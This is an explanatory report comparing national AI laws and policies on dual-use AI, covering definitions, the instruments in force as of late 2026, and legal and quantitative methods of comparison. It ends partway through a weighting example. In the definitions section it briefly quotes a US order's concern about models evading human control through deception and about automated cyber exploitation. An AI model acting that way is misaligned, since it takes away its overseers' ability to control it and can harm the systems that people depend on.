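# Governing dual-use AI: how national AI laws and policies have been compared and where they diverge

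## What is dual-use AI, and which laws and policies govern it?

Dual-use artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. A model that finds software flaws can help thieves as well as engineers, and one that explains laboratory methods to students may also explain them to someone who wants to make a weapon. Governments want to benefit from such models in science, business and defence while preventing their misuse. They have tried to do both through statutes, executive orders, licensing, export controls and voluntary guidance, and the mix differs a good deal between countries. Several of the best-known rules are not in force, so anyone comparing countries has to check which rules apply as well as what each government means by "dual-use".

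### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In export law, "dual-use" refers to civilian and military use. The EU's Regulation 2021/821 defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology that can serve both purposes, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library. Its list runs from nuclear materials to computers, lasers and avionics. Airliners and bombers both need navigation equipment, for example, so a company needs authorisation before selling listed equipment outside the EU. The concern is who else gets the equipment, not military use in itself, since the exporter's own government may well buy it too.

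AI policy more often uses "dual-use" for an ability that can help or harm, whether or not the military is involved. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists drug development among the medical uses of AI. Civilian pharmacologists doing that work benefit from knowing how a microbe infects its host or how to grow it in a laboratory. The same knowledge could bring a civilian with no training much closer to making a biological weapon.

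The usual example of dual use in cybersecurity is finding software flaws, because defenders who want to patch a flaw and attackers who want to exploit it do mostly the same work to find it. In April 2026, the US developer Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could identify and exploit such flaws, and the decision caused alarm in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches, and directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

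The civilian-military and benefit-harm meanings overlap in places. Military hackers exploit the same flaws as criminals, and Trump left it to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the US defence department, to decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough for special handling. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens those models to the sensors, lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods. EU export law also covers harmful uses, since an item that isn't on the control list still needs an authorisation if someone intends it for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. But the overlap is only partial, as a country may tightly control the export of advanced software and have no rule about what a chatbot may explain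 to people at home.

### The American definition of 2023

The best-known official definition concerns benefit and harm and does not mention military use. It comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that was trained on broad data, generally used self-supervision, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and was applicable across a wide range of contexts. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without people labelling examples for it. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The model also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public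 health or safety, or be easy to modify to do so.

The order gave three examples of such dangers:

- making it much easier for people without expertise to develop, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation.

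These risks were only examples, so a model could qualify by posing another serious risk. A model that was harmless as sold also qualified if it could easily be altered to pose such a risk, and a model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous uses. The label therefore did not indicate how well a developer had protected its model. The definition covered only models with broad training data and broad uses, so a model trained only on biological sequences could fall outside it even if it could help someone make a weapon. It also set no measure for "high levels of performance" or "serious risk", so two experts could have disagreed about whether the same model qualified.

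Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, and reported the revocation to Congress that March in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28* (2025). The definition has had no legal force since, though it still appears in the literature. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) built their account of federal policy in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* around the order. Their account was accurate when they wrote it in October 2024 but was out of date three months later.

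Trump's order of June 2026 uses the category "covered frontier model" rather than reviving the earlier term. Models fall into this category based on their cyber abilities alone, and officials are to set the threshold through a classified benchmarking process. The order does not address biological weapons or models that evade control. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

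### Terms that recur in the laws

A **general-purpose AI model** can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. (A chatbot is an AI *system*, which combines a model with an interface for using it.) The definition in the EU's AI Act, which Chun and colleagues quote, depends on whether a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. US texts usually say "foundation model", which the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define by the same three conditions: a broad training data set, a design for generality of output, and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. The European test is about what a model can do, while the American one is partly about what its makers designed it for. Today's large language models would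 probably pass both. Neither test considers danger, so whether a model is general-purpose is a separate question from whether it is dual-use. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a calculation on numbers that a computer stores in a form much like scientific notation. People easily confuse this total with a speed, for which engineers write FLOPS, operations per second. The Japanese supercomputer ABCI 3.0 has a stated peak speed of 6.22 exaFLOPS, by Prabhakar and colleagues' account, which is 6.22 × 10¹⁸ operations every second. In one day at that peak it would perform

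6.22 × 10¹⁸ × 86,400 ≈ 5.4 × 10²³ operations,

and it is a total of this sort that several laws use to decide which models they cover. New York and Illinois count any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning along with the original training run. Outsiders often have to estimate the figure. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model. To turn chip-hours into operations, one needs the speed of the chip and the share of that speed that the run actually achieved.

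Whether a model has **open weights** determines who controls it after release. Weights are the parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model and modify it. Such models are also called "open source", but Chun and colleagues prefer "open models" because it is unclear how far the AI Act's provisions on them overlap with the law on open-source software. Anthropic could hold back Mythos Preview because it had kept the weights to itself. A developer that has published its weights cannot recall the copies, and users can train the safeguards out of them. Universities and small firms can also study open-weight models and adapt them to their needs, which is why lawmakers have been reluctant to treat openness simply as a hazard.

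**Binding rules** create legal duties, whereas a company may decline **voluntary guidance** without legal penalty. A document's title does not reliably show which of these it contains. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute, but according to Prabhakar and colleagues, the government implements it through guidance, information requests and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. Executive Order 14409 binds the agencies under the president's command, but participation is voluntary for developers, and Section 3(c) expressly states that the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance with binding duties. The level of detail does not reliably show whether a document is binding either, since voluntary guidance can explain a practice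 more fully than legislation does.

**Horizontal regulation** means one law across all uses of AI, and **sectoral regulation** means separate rules for each industry or use. The AI Act is the standard example of horizontal regulation, and South Korea also has a comprehensive statute. The UK relies on its existing sectoral regulators. China's rules apply to particular uses of AI, and Chun and colleagues group it with the United States on this point, despite the Chinese state's reputation for central control. According to Chun and colleagues, general rules are coherent but abstract, and someone still has to work out how they apply to a particular case, while sectoral rules lack coherence but draw on officials who know their field. The newer frontier laws in the American states do not fit the distinction well. They cover the most capable models in any industry and address only the gravest risks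 from them.

### Which instruments are in force

No country governs AI through a single document, so Prabhakar and colleagues compare policy portfolios, meaning all the official instruments a jurisdiction uses to govern AI at a given date. The date matters because the law can change within months. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, from the spring of 2026, describes the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules as a proposal under negotiation. By August, Prabhakar and colleagues could cite the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744.

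China still had no single AI law in September 2026, according to *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026). Instead, its ministries, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, have issued a series of binding measures, accompanied by non-binding technical standards. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, brought AI into a national law for the first time.

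The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so much federal policy is set by executive orders, which a president can quickly revoke. Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 called for a plan to strengthen US leadership and remove barriers to AI development. In December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which, according to the University of Turku, told the Commerce Secretary to identify "onerous" state AI laws and the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge them. The most recent of these orders, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), reportedly made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so anyone searching federal documents from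 late 2026 needs both terms. Six AI companies also reportedly signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and three states now have laws on frontier models. California was the first, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. Its effective date is January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

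Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025) presented the December 2025 text of New York's law as final, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed another version on 27 March 2026, which the law firm Davis Polk identifies as final. That version is now law as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law modelled largely on the other two, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

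Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them. That may prove right, but as of December 2026 only California's law is in effect. States can also narrow their laws. Colorado repealed its broad 2024 AI act and replaced it with a more limited one, as Chee notes.

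The table gives the position in December 2026, but its entries for South Korea, Japan, the UK and India rely on a survey that covers developments only up to 15 August.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Legal form | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Binding regulation | In force since 1 August 2024; applies in stages, some of them postponed | Prabhakar and colleagues |
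| European Union | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code | Published 10 July 2025 | University of Turku |
| US, federal | Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Revoked 20 January 2025 | U.S. House of Representatives |
| US, federal | Executive Order 14179 | Executive order | In force since January 2025 | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| US, federal | Executive Order 14365 | Executive order | In force since 11 December 2025 | Federal Register |
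| US, federal | Executive Order 14409 | Executive order; voluntary for developers | In force since 2 June 2026 | White House |
| US, federal | "Super Intelligence" order | Executive order | In force since 29 September 2026 | White House |
| California | SB 53 | State statute | In force since 1 January 2026 | DLA Piper |
| New York | RAISE Act | State statute | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
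| Illinois | SB 315 | State statute | Enacted; takes effect in two steps, on 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| China | Algorithm Recommendation Provisions | Binding ministerial rules | In force since March 2022 | Chun and colleagues |
| China | Deep Synthesis Provisions; labelling measures for synthetic content | Binding ministerial rules | In force since January 2023 and September 2025 | Chun and colleagues; University of Turku |
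| China | Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Binding ministerial rules | In force since August 2023 | Chun and colleagues |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | National statute | On the statute book | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | National statute without penalties for companies | Enacted 2025; in operation | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| United Kingdom | Powers of existing regulators | Sectoral regulation | In operation | Prabhakar and colleagues |
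| Singapore | AI governance frameworks; sector rules | Voluntary guidance, with separate rules for some sectors | In operation | Chee |
| India | Data protection law; AI governance structure | Statute, with AI arrangements alongside | AI arrangements still evolving | Prabhakar and colleagues |

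## How do legal scholars compare AI laws?

Legal scholars mostly compare AI laws by reading them. They pick a few governments, collect official texts, sort the provisions under common headings and try to explain why the governments chose differently. Other researchers turn the texts into scores, which raises separate problems. Reading keeps more detail than scoring, but the result depends heavily on which texts a researcher picks and whether they are still current.

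### The steps of a comparison

Legal scholars start by choosing which jurisdictions to compare. Many studies compare the EU, the US and China, which have large markets and very different governments. Prabhakar and colleagues picked eight jurisdictions from a list of thirteen to cover different levels of technical capacity and different forms of government. They warn that the eight are "not a representative sample of governments". Comparing hand-picked jurisdictions can show that a type of law exists, but not how common it is.

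The researcher then chooses which texts to compare, and this choice can determine the result. Someone who reads only AI statutes will find very little for the UK, but would find plenty by including the rules of its financial and medical regulators, which apply their existing powers to AI. Voluntary codes and bills that never passed are also hard to handle, because they may show what a government wants but don't create any duties.

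The researcher next sets the dimensions, which are the headings for sorting the provisions. Governments often use different words for similar duties, so *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) proposed a standard vocabulary for features such as whom a rule covers and what it requires. The researcher then reads the provisions side by side.

How closely scholars read AI laws affects which differences they find. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, coded AI rules from around the world with a single taxonomy and found differences on three levels. Governments prioritised different principles from the AI list drawn up by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. They used different requirements to pursue the same principle. Even when they used the same requirement, the details differed enough to cause trouble for companies working in several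 countries. A table that only marks whether each country requires labelling, for example, would miss those details.

The hardest part of comparing AI laws is explaining why they differ. Chun and colleagues attribute the differences partly to whether a society places more trust in central authority or in a market of competing interests. That is plausible, but the EU may also regulate more strictly because it has fewer large AI companies to object, or because its institutions are used to writing product-safety rules. With only three or four governments to compare, there are more possible causes than cases, and scholars cannot tell from the laws alone which cause mattered.

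### The EU, China and the US in 2024

Chun and colleagues compared the EU, China and the US, with California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) as their example of state legislation. Schroeder de Witt wrote about the EU, Chun about China and the US, and Elkins about the US, and each reviewed the others' sections. They did not use a fixed set of headings, so the EU section is mainly about risk categories, the Chinese one about registration and industrial policy, and the American one about the tasks in an executive order. This let them concentrate on what is distinctive in each place, but readers cannot always look up the same point for all three.

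Legal scholars call the EU's approach preventive. The AI Act began as a product-safety law, and the European Parliament pressed to include fundamental rights. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their uses and puts most duties on developers, many of which apply before a product goes on sale. Chun and colleagues go further and write that the EU's rules "prohibit activities unless explicitly permitted". This is too strong, since they also explain that the Act leaves systems with little or no risk unregulated. "Preventive" fairly describes the rules for high-risk systems, but not the Act as a whole.

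Chun and colleagues describe China's rules as the most onerous of the three on paper. A developer must get approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China and register its model for public use. It must also document lawful sources for its training data, keep out prohibited political content, pass a security assessment before launch and monitor the model afterwards. Chun and colleagues add that officials informally give smaller companies more leeway than giants such as Baidu and Alibaba, because the government sees small firms as a source of innovation.

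By March 2024, developers had registered 546 AI models in China, of which only 70 were large language models. Chun and colleagues contrast this with the more than 500,000 open models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and suggest that registration slows innovation. The comparison is weak because the Chinese figure covers models registered in one country, while anyone in the world can upload a slightly modified copy of someone else's model to Hugging Face. Comparing how many AI services Chinese companies launched before and after the rules took effect would be more informative.

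The American approach is permissive in their terms. Companies may generally go ahead unless they break an existing law, such as those on consumer protection or negligence, and many agencies share the job of applying those laws. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order of 2023, kept this structure. It gave more than 100 tasks to more than 50 federal entities instead of creating a central AI regulator. Chun and colleagues count the requirements in each policy area, along with the entities responsible for them:

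| Policy area | Requirements | Federal entities |
|---|---|---|
| Federal use of AI | 29 | 40 |
| Safety and security | 27 | 30 |
| Innovation and competition | 21 | 10 |
| Bias and civil rights | 9 | 8 |
| Consumer protection | 9 | 5 |
| Privacy | 6 | 9 |
| International leadership | 6 | 7 |
| Worker support | 4 | 2 |

The requirements total 111, but the entities cannot be totaled because some agencies appear in several rows. Chun and colleagues treat the counts as a loose guide to the administration's priorities. The guide is loose because a one-off report counts as much as a permanent duty. The counts are an even poorer guide to the burden on companies. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Alanoca and colleagues (2025) examined the same order and found only one direct requirement for industry, which was to report on dual-use foundation models above a compute threshold.

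### How well the 2024 account has held up

Parts of the paper were soon out of date. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after Chun and colleagues had written most of their analysis. They added a passage about the veto but left the bill as "pending" in the abstract. They also describe at length the bill's audits, incident reports and shutdown requirement, none of which took effect. They expected the debate to influence later legislation, and California enacted a lighter law on frontier models, SB 53, a year later.

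President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order in January 2025 weakened the comparison more. Chun and colleagues had called the American strategy arguably "more immediately actionable" than the EU's, noting that the White House had met the order's 180-day and 270-day deadlines. The strategy was quick because a president can issue an order without waiting for Congress, and the next president could cancel it easily for the same reason. Federal policy towards AI companies remained largely permissive, but the system of tasks and deadlines lost its legal basis.

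They also thought that the EU and China had relatively stable frameworks. The EU has since amended its Act and postponed some of it. They listed a comprehensive Chinese AI law as expected in 2024 or 2025 but said the outcome was uncertain. China still had no such law in September 2026.

Their reading of the AI Act has a more basic problem, which later events did not cause. Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices. Among these, Chun and colleagues include AI systems that leave users unaware they are dealing with AI, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation (sorting people by physical features) and systems that produce deepfakes. The adopted text, available in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, deals with all of these in Article 50, and there it requires disclosure:

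- Developers must design systems such as chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Anyone using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it, as the European Commission also explains in its guidance.
- Anyone using AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for art and satire.

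Chun and colleagues were partly right, because Article 5 bans some uses of the same technologies. The list in Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* includes emotion recognition in the workplace and biometric categorisation. An employer who uses AI to read workers' emotions may therefore be breaking the law, while a shop that does the same to its customers has to tell them, among other duties. Applying the final wording of Article 5 still requires a case-by-case assessment, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

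Lawmakers have also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and certain non-consensual intimate deepfakes, with effect from December 2026. In April 2026, the compliance firm Modulos still described these bans as proposals. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, which still requires other deepfakes to be disclosed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says this requirement has applied since 2 August.

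Chun and colleagues seem to have worked from drafts of the EU AI Act. They cite an "Article D" and an "Article 28(2a)", which predate the final numbering. Their reference list numbers the Act 2024/123 instead of 2024/1689 and links to the European Commission's 2021 proposal. This matters for the comparison because confusing a duty to disclose with a ban makes the EU look stricter, and so further from the US, than it is.

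### A taxonomy of binding laws

Alanoca and colleagues tried to make comparisons more systematic by asking the same questions about every law. They were worried that governments use the phrase "AI regulation" for both binding rules and voluntary guidance, which could lead people to think they have legal protection when they don't. Their taxonomy has eleven metrics:

| Metric | What the researchers record |
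|---|---|
| Status | Whether lawmakers have adopted the text |
| Novelty | Whether it is a new AI law or an adaptation of older law |
| Maturity of the digital legal landscape | How developed the surrounding rules are, for example on data protection |
| Reach | Whether it covers companies, government bodies or individuals |
| Enforcement | Reporting, outside audits, the responsible agency, liability and supervised testing |
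| Sanctions | Criminal charges, fines and orders to stop |
| Operationalisation | Technical standards, audits and expert staff |
| International cooperation | Alignment with international frameworks |
| Stakeholder consultation | Whether civil society and companies took part |
| Regulatory approach | Duties before release (*ex ante*) or remedies after harm (*ex post*) |
| Regulation layer | Whether it targets a technology or particular applications |

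The last of these metrics is especially relevant to dual-use AI. A rule about a technology can apply to a powerful model before anyone has decided how to use it. If a law instead regulates applications such as hiring or medical diagnosis, it may never cover a model that could help someone make a weapon, because no one sells a product for that purpose.

Alanoca and colleagues applied the taxonomy to five texts. They found that Executive Order 14110 and China's Interim Measures for generative AI mainly target technologies. They described the EU's AI Act, Canada's proposed AI and Data Act and Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 as hybrids that first targeted applications and later added provisions on general-purpose AI.

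The paper compares texts chosen because they were binding, influential and different from one another, and leaves out governments that rely on principles or guidance. But by the time it appeared in May 2025, only the European and Chinese texts had been adopted and not revoked. Trump had revoked the American order, Canada's bill had stalled, and Brazil's had passed the Senate but not the Chamber of Deputies. One metric in the taxonomy records each text's status, but the others don't take it into account. Canada's stalled bill and the EU's Act both get "high" for duties before release and "medium" for remedies afterwards.

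Those ratings also require more judgement than Alanoca and colleagues intended. They wanted elements that coders could assess "without excessive discretion", but they don't say where "medium" ends and "high" begins. The team resolved discrepancies in regular meetings, which makes the ratings more consistent, but readers can't tell how often two people working separately would have agreed. They also treat Canada inconsistently. In the main text, they say that Canada added provisions on general-purpose AI, but in the coding table they say that the bill does not directly target such models. They may have been describing different versions of the bill.

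The taxonomy covers information that can't be found in the laws themselves. The team interviewed regulators and independent experts and looked into who had taken part in drafting the laws. For Canada, they cite a preliminary analysis by Andrew Clement, which found that 216 of the 253 stakeholders consulted, or about 85%, were from business. This suggests that the consultations are a place to look for companies' influence, though it doesn't prove that companies got the bill they wanted.

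### Case studies and use cases

Case studies can give a better idea of how rules work in practice. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, assesses the EU, the US, the UK and China on five criteria: how well their rules reduce risk, how much they cover, how easily they adapt, how far they ensure transparency and accountability, and how much they involve outside groups. The study then gives one case for each jurisdiction:

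- an AI tool for reading chest X-rays at a German university hospital;
- a carmaker's trial of self-driving cars in California;
- a British start-up that judges borrowers partly by their social media and phone use;
- a Chinese city's facial recognition system.

The cases include details that a general description would miss. For instance, California required proof of safety testing and insurance for driverless cars, while neighbouring states asked for less. But each case comes from a different industry as well as a different jurisdiction. If the German hospital found compliance expensive and the British start-up found its regulators flexible, that could be because one works in medicine and the other in lending. The Chinese case also differs in that the user is a city government.

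In the German case, Al-Maamari attributes extra staffing at the hospital to the AI Act's assessment and monitoring duties for high-risk systems. Those duties did not yet apply in 2025, and the EU has since postponed them, so the staffing costs could only have come from early preparation or from other laws. The finding that AI cut diagnostic time by about 90% comes from a general review of medical AI, not from this hospital. Al-Maamari also lists interviews among the sources but does not say how many, so it is hard to judge how much they contributed.

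In *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases*, Sharma, Koysev and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of mixed industries by comparing how the laws of the EU, the US and China treat the same three uses of AI. For each use, they record what makes it count as high-risk, which controls the law requires, who enforces them, and how well the rules support the FAIR principles that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

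The first use is a robotic arm that helps patients recover movement by reading their brain signals. In the EU, the AI Act applies to it alongside medical-device and data-protection law. The US has no comparable AI statute, but the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices before sale. A study limited to AI laws would have found almost no US rules for the device and given the false impression that nobody checks it there.

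The law is less settled for the other two uses. One is automated debt collection through a central bank's digital currency. Only China has such a currency in use, so the European and American entries mostly discuss how existing or proposed laws might apply. The other is software that allocates time on scarce AI chips among researchers. The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't explicitly include it, American institutions set their own policies, and China's algorithm rules apply only indirectly. This method works well for finding uses that all three legal systems barely address, which a comparison that starts from the laws would likely miss.

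Sharma and colleagues use the AI Act as their standard for comparison, which favours the EU. Their tables have a row for high-risk classification, where the American entry is often "no unified classification". That is a gap by European standards, but American agencies may still regulate a product in other ways. The European categories are also not always clear. Al-Maamari cites an appliedAI Institute for Europe study of more than 100 AI systems, in which 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were uncertain.

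Sharma and colleagues also rate the EU's enforcement as "strong". About a year after the Article 5 bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them, so the rating is better evidence of the powers the law grants than of their use. None of the three uses involves weapons or hacking, so the results provide little evidence about dual-use risks. Researchers could easily adapt the method, for example by asking which laws would apply to a chatbot that explains how to grow a dangerous microbe.

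### A checklist for frontier models

A comparison can also stick to one subject. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, uses a common checklist to compare nine texts on the most capable models. They are:

- six bills from American states: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630;
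- the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice;
- the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed in 2024;
- a proposal by Anthropic for a transparency law.

The checklist covers duties such as publishing a safety plan, as well as which models, companies and harms each text covers. Since all nine texts address roughly the same problem, they are easier to compare than whole AI laws. CSIS also included bills that failed or had not yet passed, which makes the comparison more useful. For example, Senator Scott Wiener introduced both SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which Newsom signed, so the differences between them give some idea of what was politically possible in California.

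The nine texts differ greatly in legal force, though. They include a vetoed bill, pending bills, voluntary commitments and a company's proposal, so a measure could appear in most of the texts even if most of the governments don't require it. The texts are also not all independent of one another. Illinois modelled its law largely on California's and New York's, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence of a general consensus than if each state had drafted its law separately.

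CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over the frameworks of Google and OpenAI because Anthropic wrote it for legislators and published it while they were debating the main state bills. This is a sensible reason, but one company's proposal can't represent the whole industry. None of the nine texts is Chinese, and CSIS notes that voices from the Global South are missing. Any agreement the checklist shows is therefore mostly among American states, the EU and large AI companies.

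### Why descriptions of China vary

China is a useful test of how reliable these methods are, because scholars describe its laws differently. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) divides countries into those with a horizontal law and those that regulate AI in particular contexts, and places China only "potentially" in the second group. Later studies classify China more definitely, but they disagree about how to classify it.

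| Study | Description of China |
|---|---|
| *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* | Potentially context-specific |
| Chun and colleagues | Rules for particular uses; central guidance with relatively lax enforcement |
| Al-Maamari | Centralised and control-oriented |
| Alanoca and colleagues | Between horizontal and sectoral; highly centralised enforcement |
| Sharma and colleagues | Comprehensive and mandatory; strong enforcement |

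Some of these descriptions are compatible, since a powerful central agency can issue separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. The descriptions of enforcement as "relatively lax" and "strong" are harder to reconcile. Chun and colleagues were referring to small companies, which may explain part of the difference. They relied largely on other scholars' and journalists' accounts, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their information on Chinese enforcement comes from secondary sources. Neither team counted how often officials had acted against companies.

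Translation adds to the uncertainty. Al-Maamari warns that English versions of Chinese policy documents can lose legal or cultural nuances, and cites research by Sabine Mokry on differences between Chinese foreign-policy statements and their official translations. For China's Interim Measures, Alanoca and colleagues cite an English document by the accounting firm PwC and the law firm Tiang & Partners. A translation may be enough to show that a company must register, but the exact scope of a duty can depend on a single word, so determining it requires reading the Chinese text.

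Scholars who rely on summaries can misdescribe even texts written in English. Alanoca and colleagues and CSIS both explain the compute thresholds as operations per second, which measures speed, but the thresholds in the laws are based on the total number of operations.

Finally, scholars tend to study the same well-known texts. All the studies above discuss the EU's AI Act or the code that accompanies it, so their agreement about Europe partly reflects repeated readings of one law. Lesser-known laws can matter more for dual-use AI. For instance, none of these studies has export control as a main heading, though it is one of the few areas of law that governments designed specifically for dual-use technology.

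## Can national AI policies be scored or measured?

Researchers often use quantitative methods to compare more laws than they can read closely. Some grade a country's policies against a fixed set of questions, others combine facts about each country into an index, and others use computers to sort and search the texts. The results can look precise but still conflict. Norway, for example, ranks first of 135 countries in one recent index and 28th of 40 in another. The two indices measure different things, and neither has a separate score for dual-use AI.

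### Grading a policy portfolio

Prabhakar and colleagues designed a framework for grading what a government's AI policies provide on paper. It has 25 criteria in five categories. Each criterion has one or more sub-criteria, which are the items that people actually score. The procedure has five steps:

1. The scorers choose a cut-off date and list the official documents that the government had adopted by then. Fixing the list first stops them from mixing old and new rules, or from adding a favourable document after seeing a weak result.
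2. They give each sub-criterion a score from 1 to 5 and cite the provision that supports it. A 1 means that they searched and found nothing, and a 2 that the government only acknowledges the issue. A 3 is for a concrete but incomplete provision, a 4 for a clear one, and a 5 for one that sets out in detail who must do what.
3. If they can't tell whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average.
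4. They combine the scores using weights.
5. At least two people score the same portfolio separately and calculate how far they agree before discussing their differences.

The "not scorable" rule can change a result noticeably. Suppose three of the four items under one criterion score 4, 3 and 2, and the fourth depends on a document with no reliable translation. The criterion scores 3, the average of the three known scores. If the scorers had given the unknown item a 1, the average would have fallen to 2.5, and the country would have lost points because the scorers couldn't read the document. Scorers must also report what share of the items they could score, since an average based on a few items is weak evidence about the whole portfolio.

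Prabhakar and colleagues suggest weighted Cohen's kappa for measuring agreement between two scorers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it treats a 2 and a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 2 and a 5. The scorers have to choose the weights in advance. A gap of three points can count three times as much as a gap of one (linear weights) or nine times as much (quadratic weights). Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, measures agreement among more than two scorers.

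The choice of documents matters as much here as it does for legal scholars. By default, the framework leaves out laws made below the national level. Unless the scorers declared a wider scope, a score for the United States would therefore omit the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which are the main binding American rules written for the most capable models.

### The formula and its weights

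The overall score is a weighted average at three levels:

$$S = \sum_{c}\sum_{j}\sum_{k} u_c \, v_{cj} \, t_{cjk} \, s_{cjk}$$

- $S$ is the overall score, from 1 to 5.
- $c$ is one of the five categories, and $u_c$ is its weight.
- $j$ is a criterion in category $c$, and $v_{cj}$ is its share of that category.
- $k$ is a sub-criterion under criterion $j$, and $t_{cjk}$ is its share of that criterion.
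- $s_{cjk}$ is the score from 1 to 5 that the scorers gave the sub-criterion.

The weights within each group add up to 1, and by default they are equal. Each category therefore counts for 20%. But equal weights within groups don't give every item the same influence. The sub-criterion "Misuse and Dual-Use Prevention" is one of four under its criterion, which is one of five in the safety category, so its share of the total is

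1/5 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/100.

A country that went from having no measures against misuse to having a comprehensive framework would raise its overall score by only 0.04 points. The item on supply chains and national self-sufficiency counts twice as much as the one on misuse, because it shares its criterion with only one other item. The item on having an implementation plan is the only one under its criterion and counts for 3.3% of the total. Other items are relevant to dual-use AI, such as coverage of advanced models and emergency protocols, but someone interested mainly in misuse would learn very little from the total score.

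Researchers can choose other weights, and the choice can decide which country comes out ahead. Take two imaginary portfolios:

| Category | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk governance and safety | 5 | 2 |
| Effectiveness and feasibility | 4 | 4 |
| Comprehensiveness and scope | 3 | 4 |
| User rights, protection and agency | 4 | 3 |
| Socioeconomic impact and innovation | 2 | 5 |
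| Average with equal weights | 3.6 | 3.6 |

With equal weights they tie. If a researcher gives safety 60% of the weight and each other category 10%, the totals become

A: 0.6 × 5 + 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 4 + 2) = 4.3

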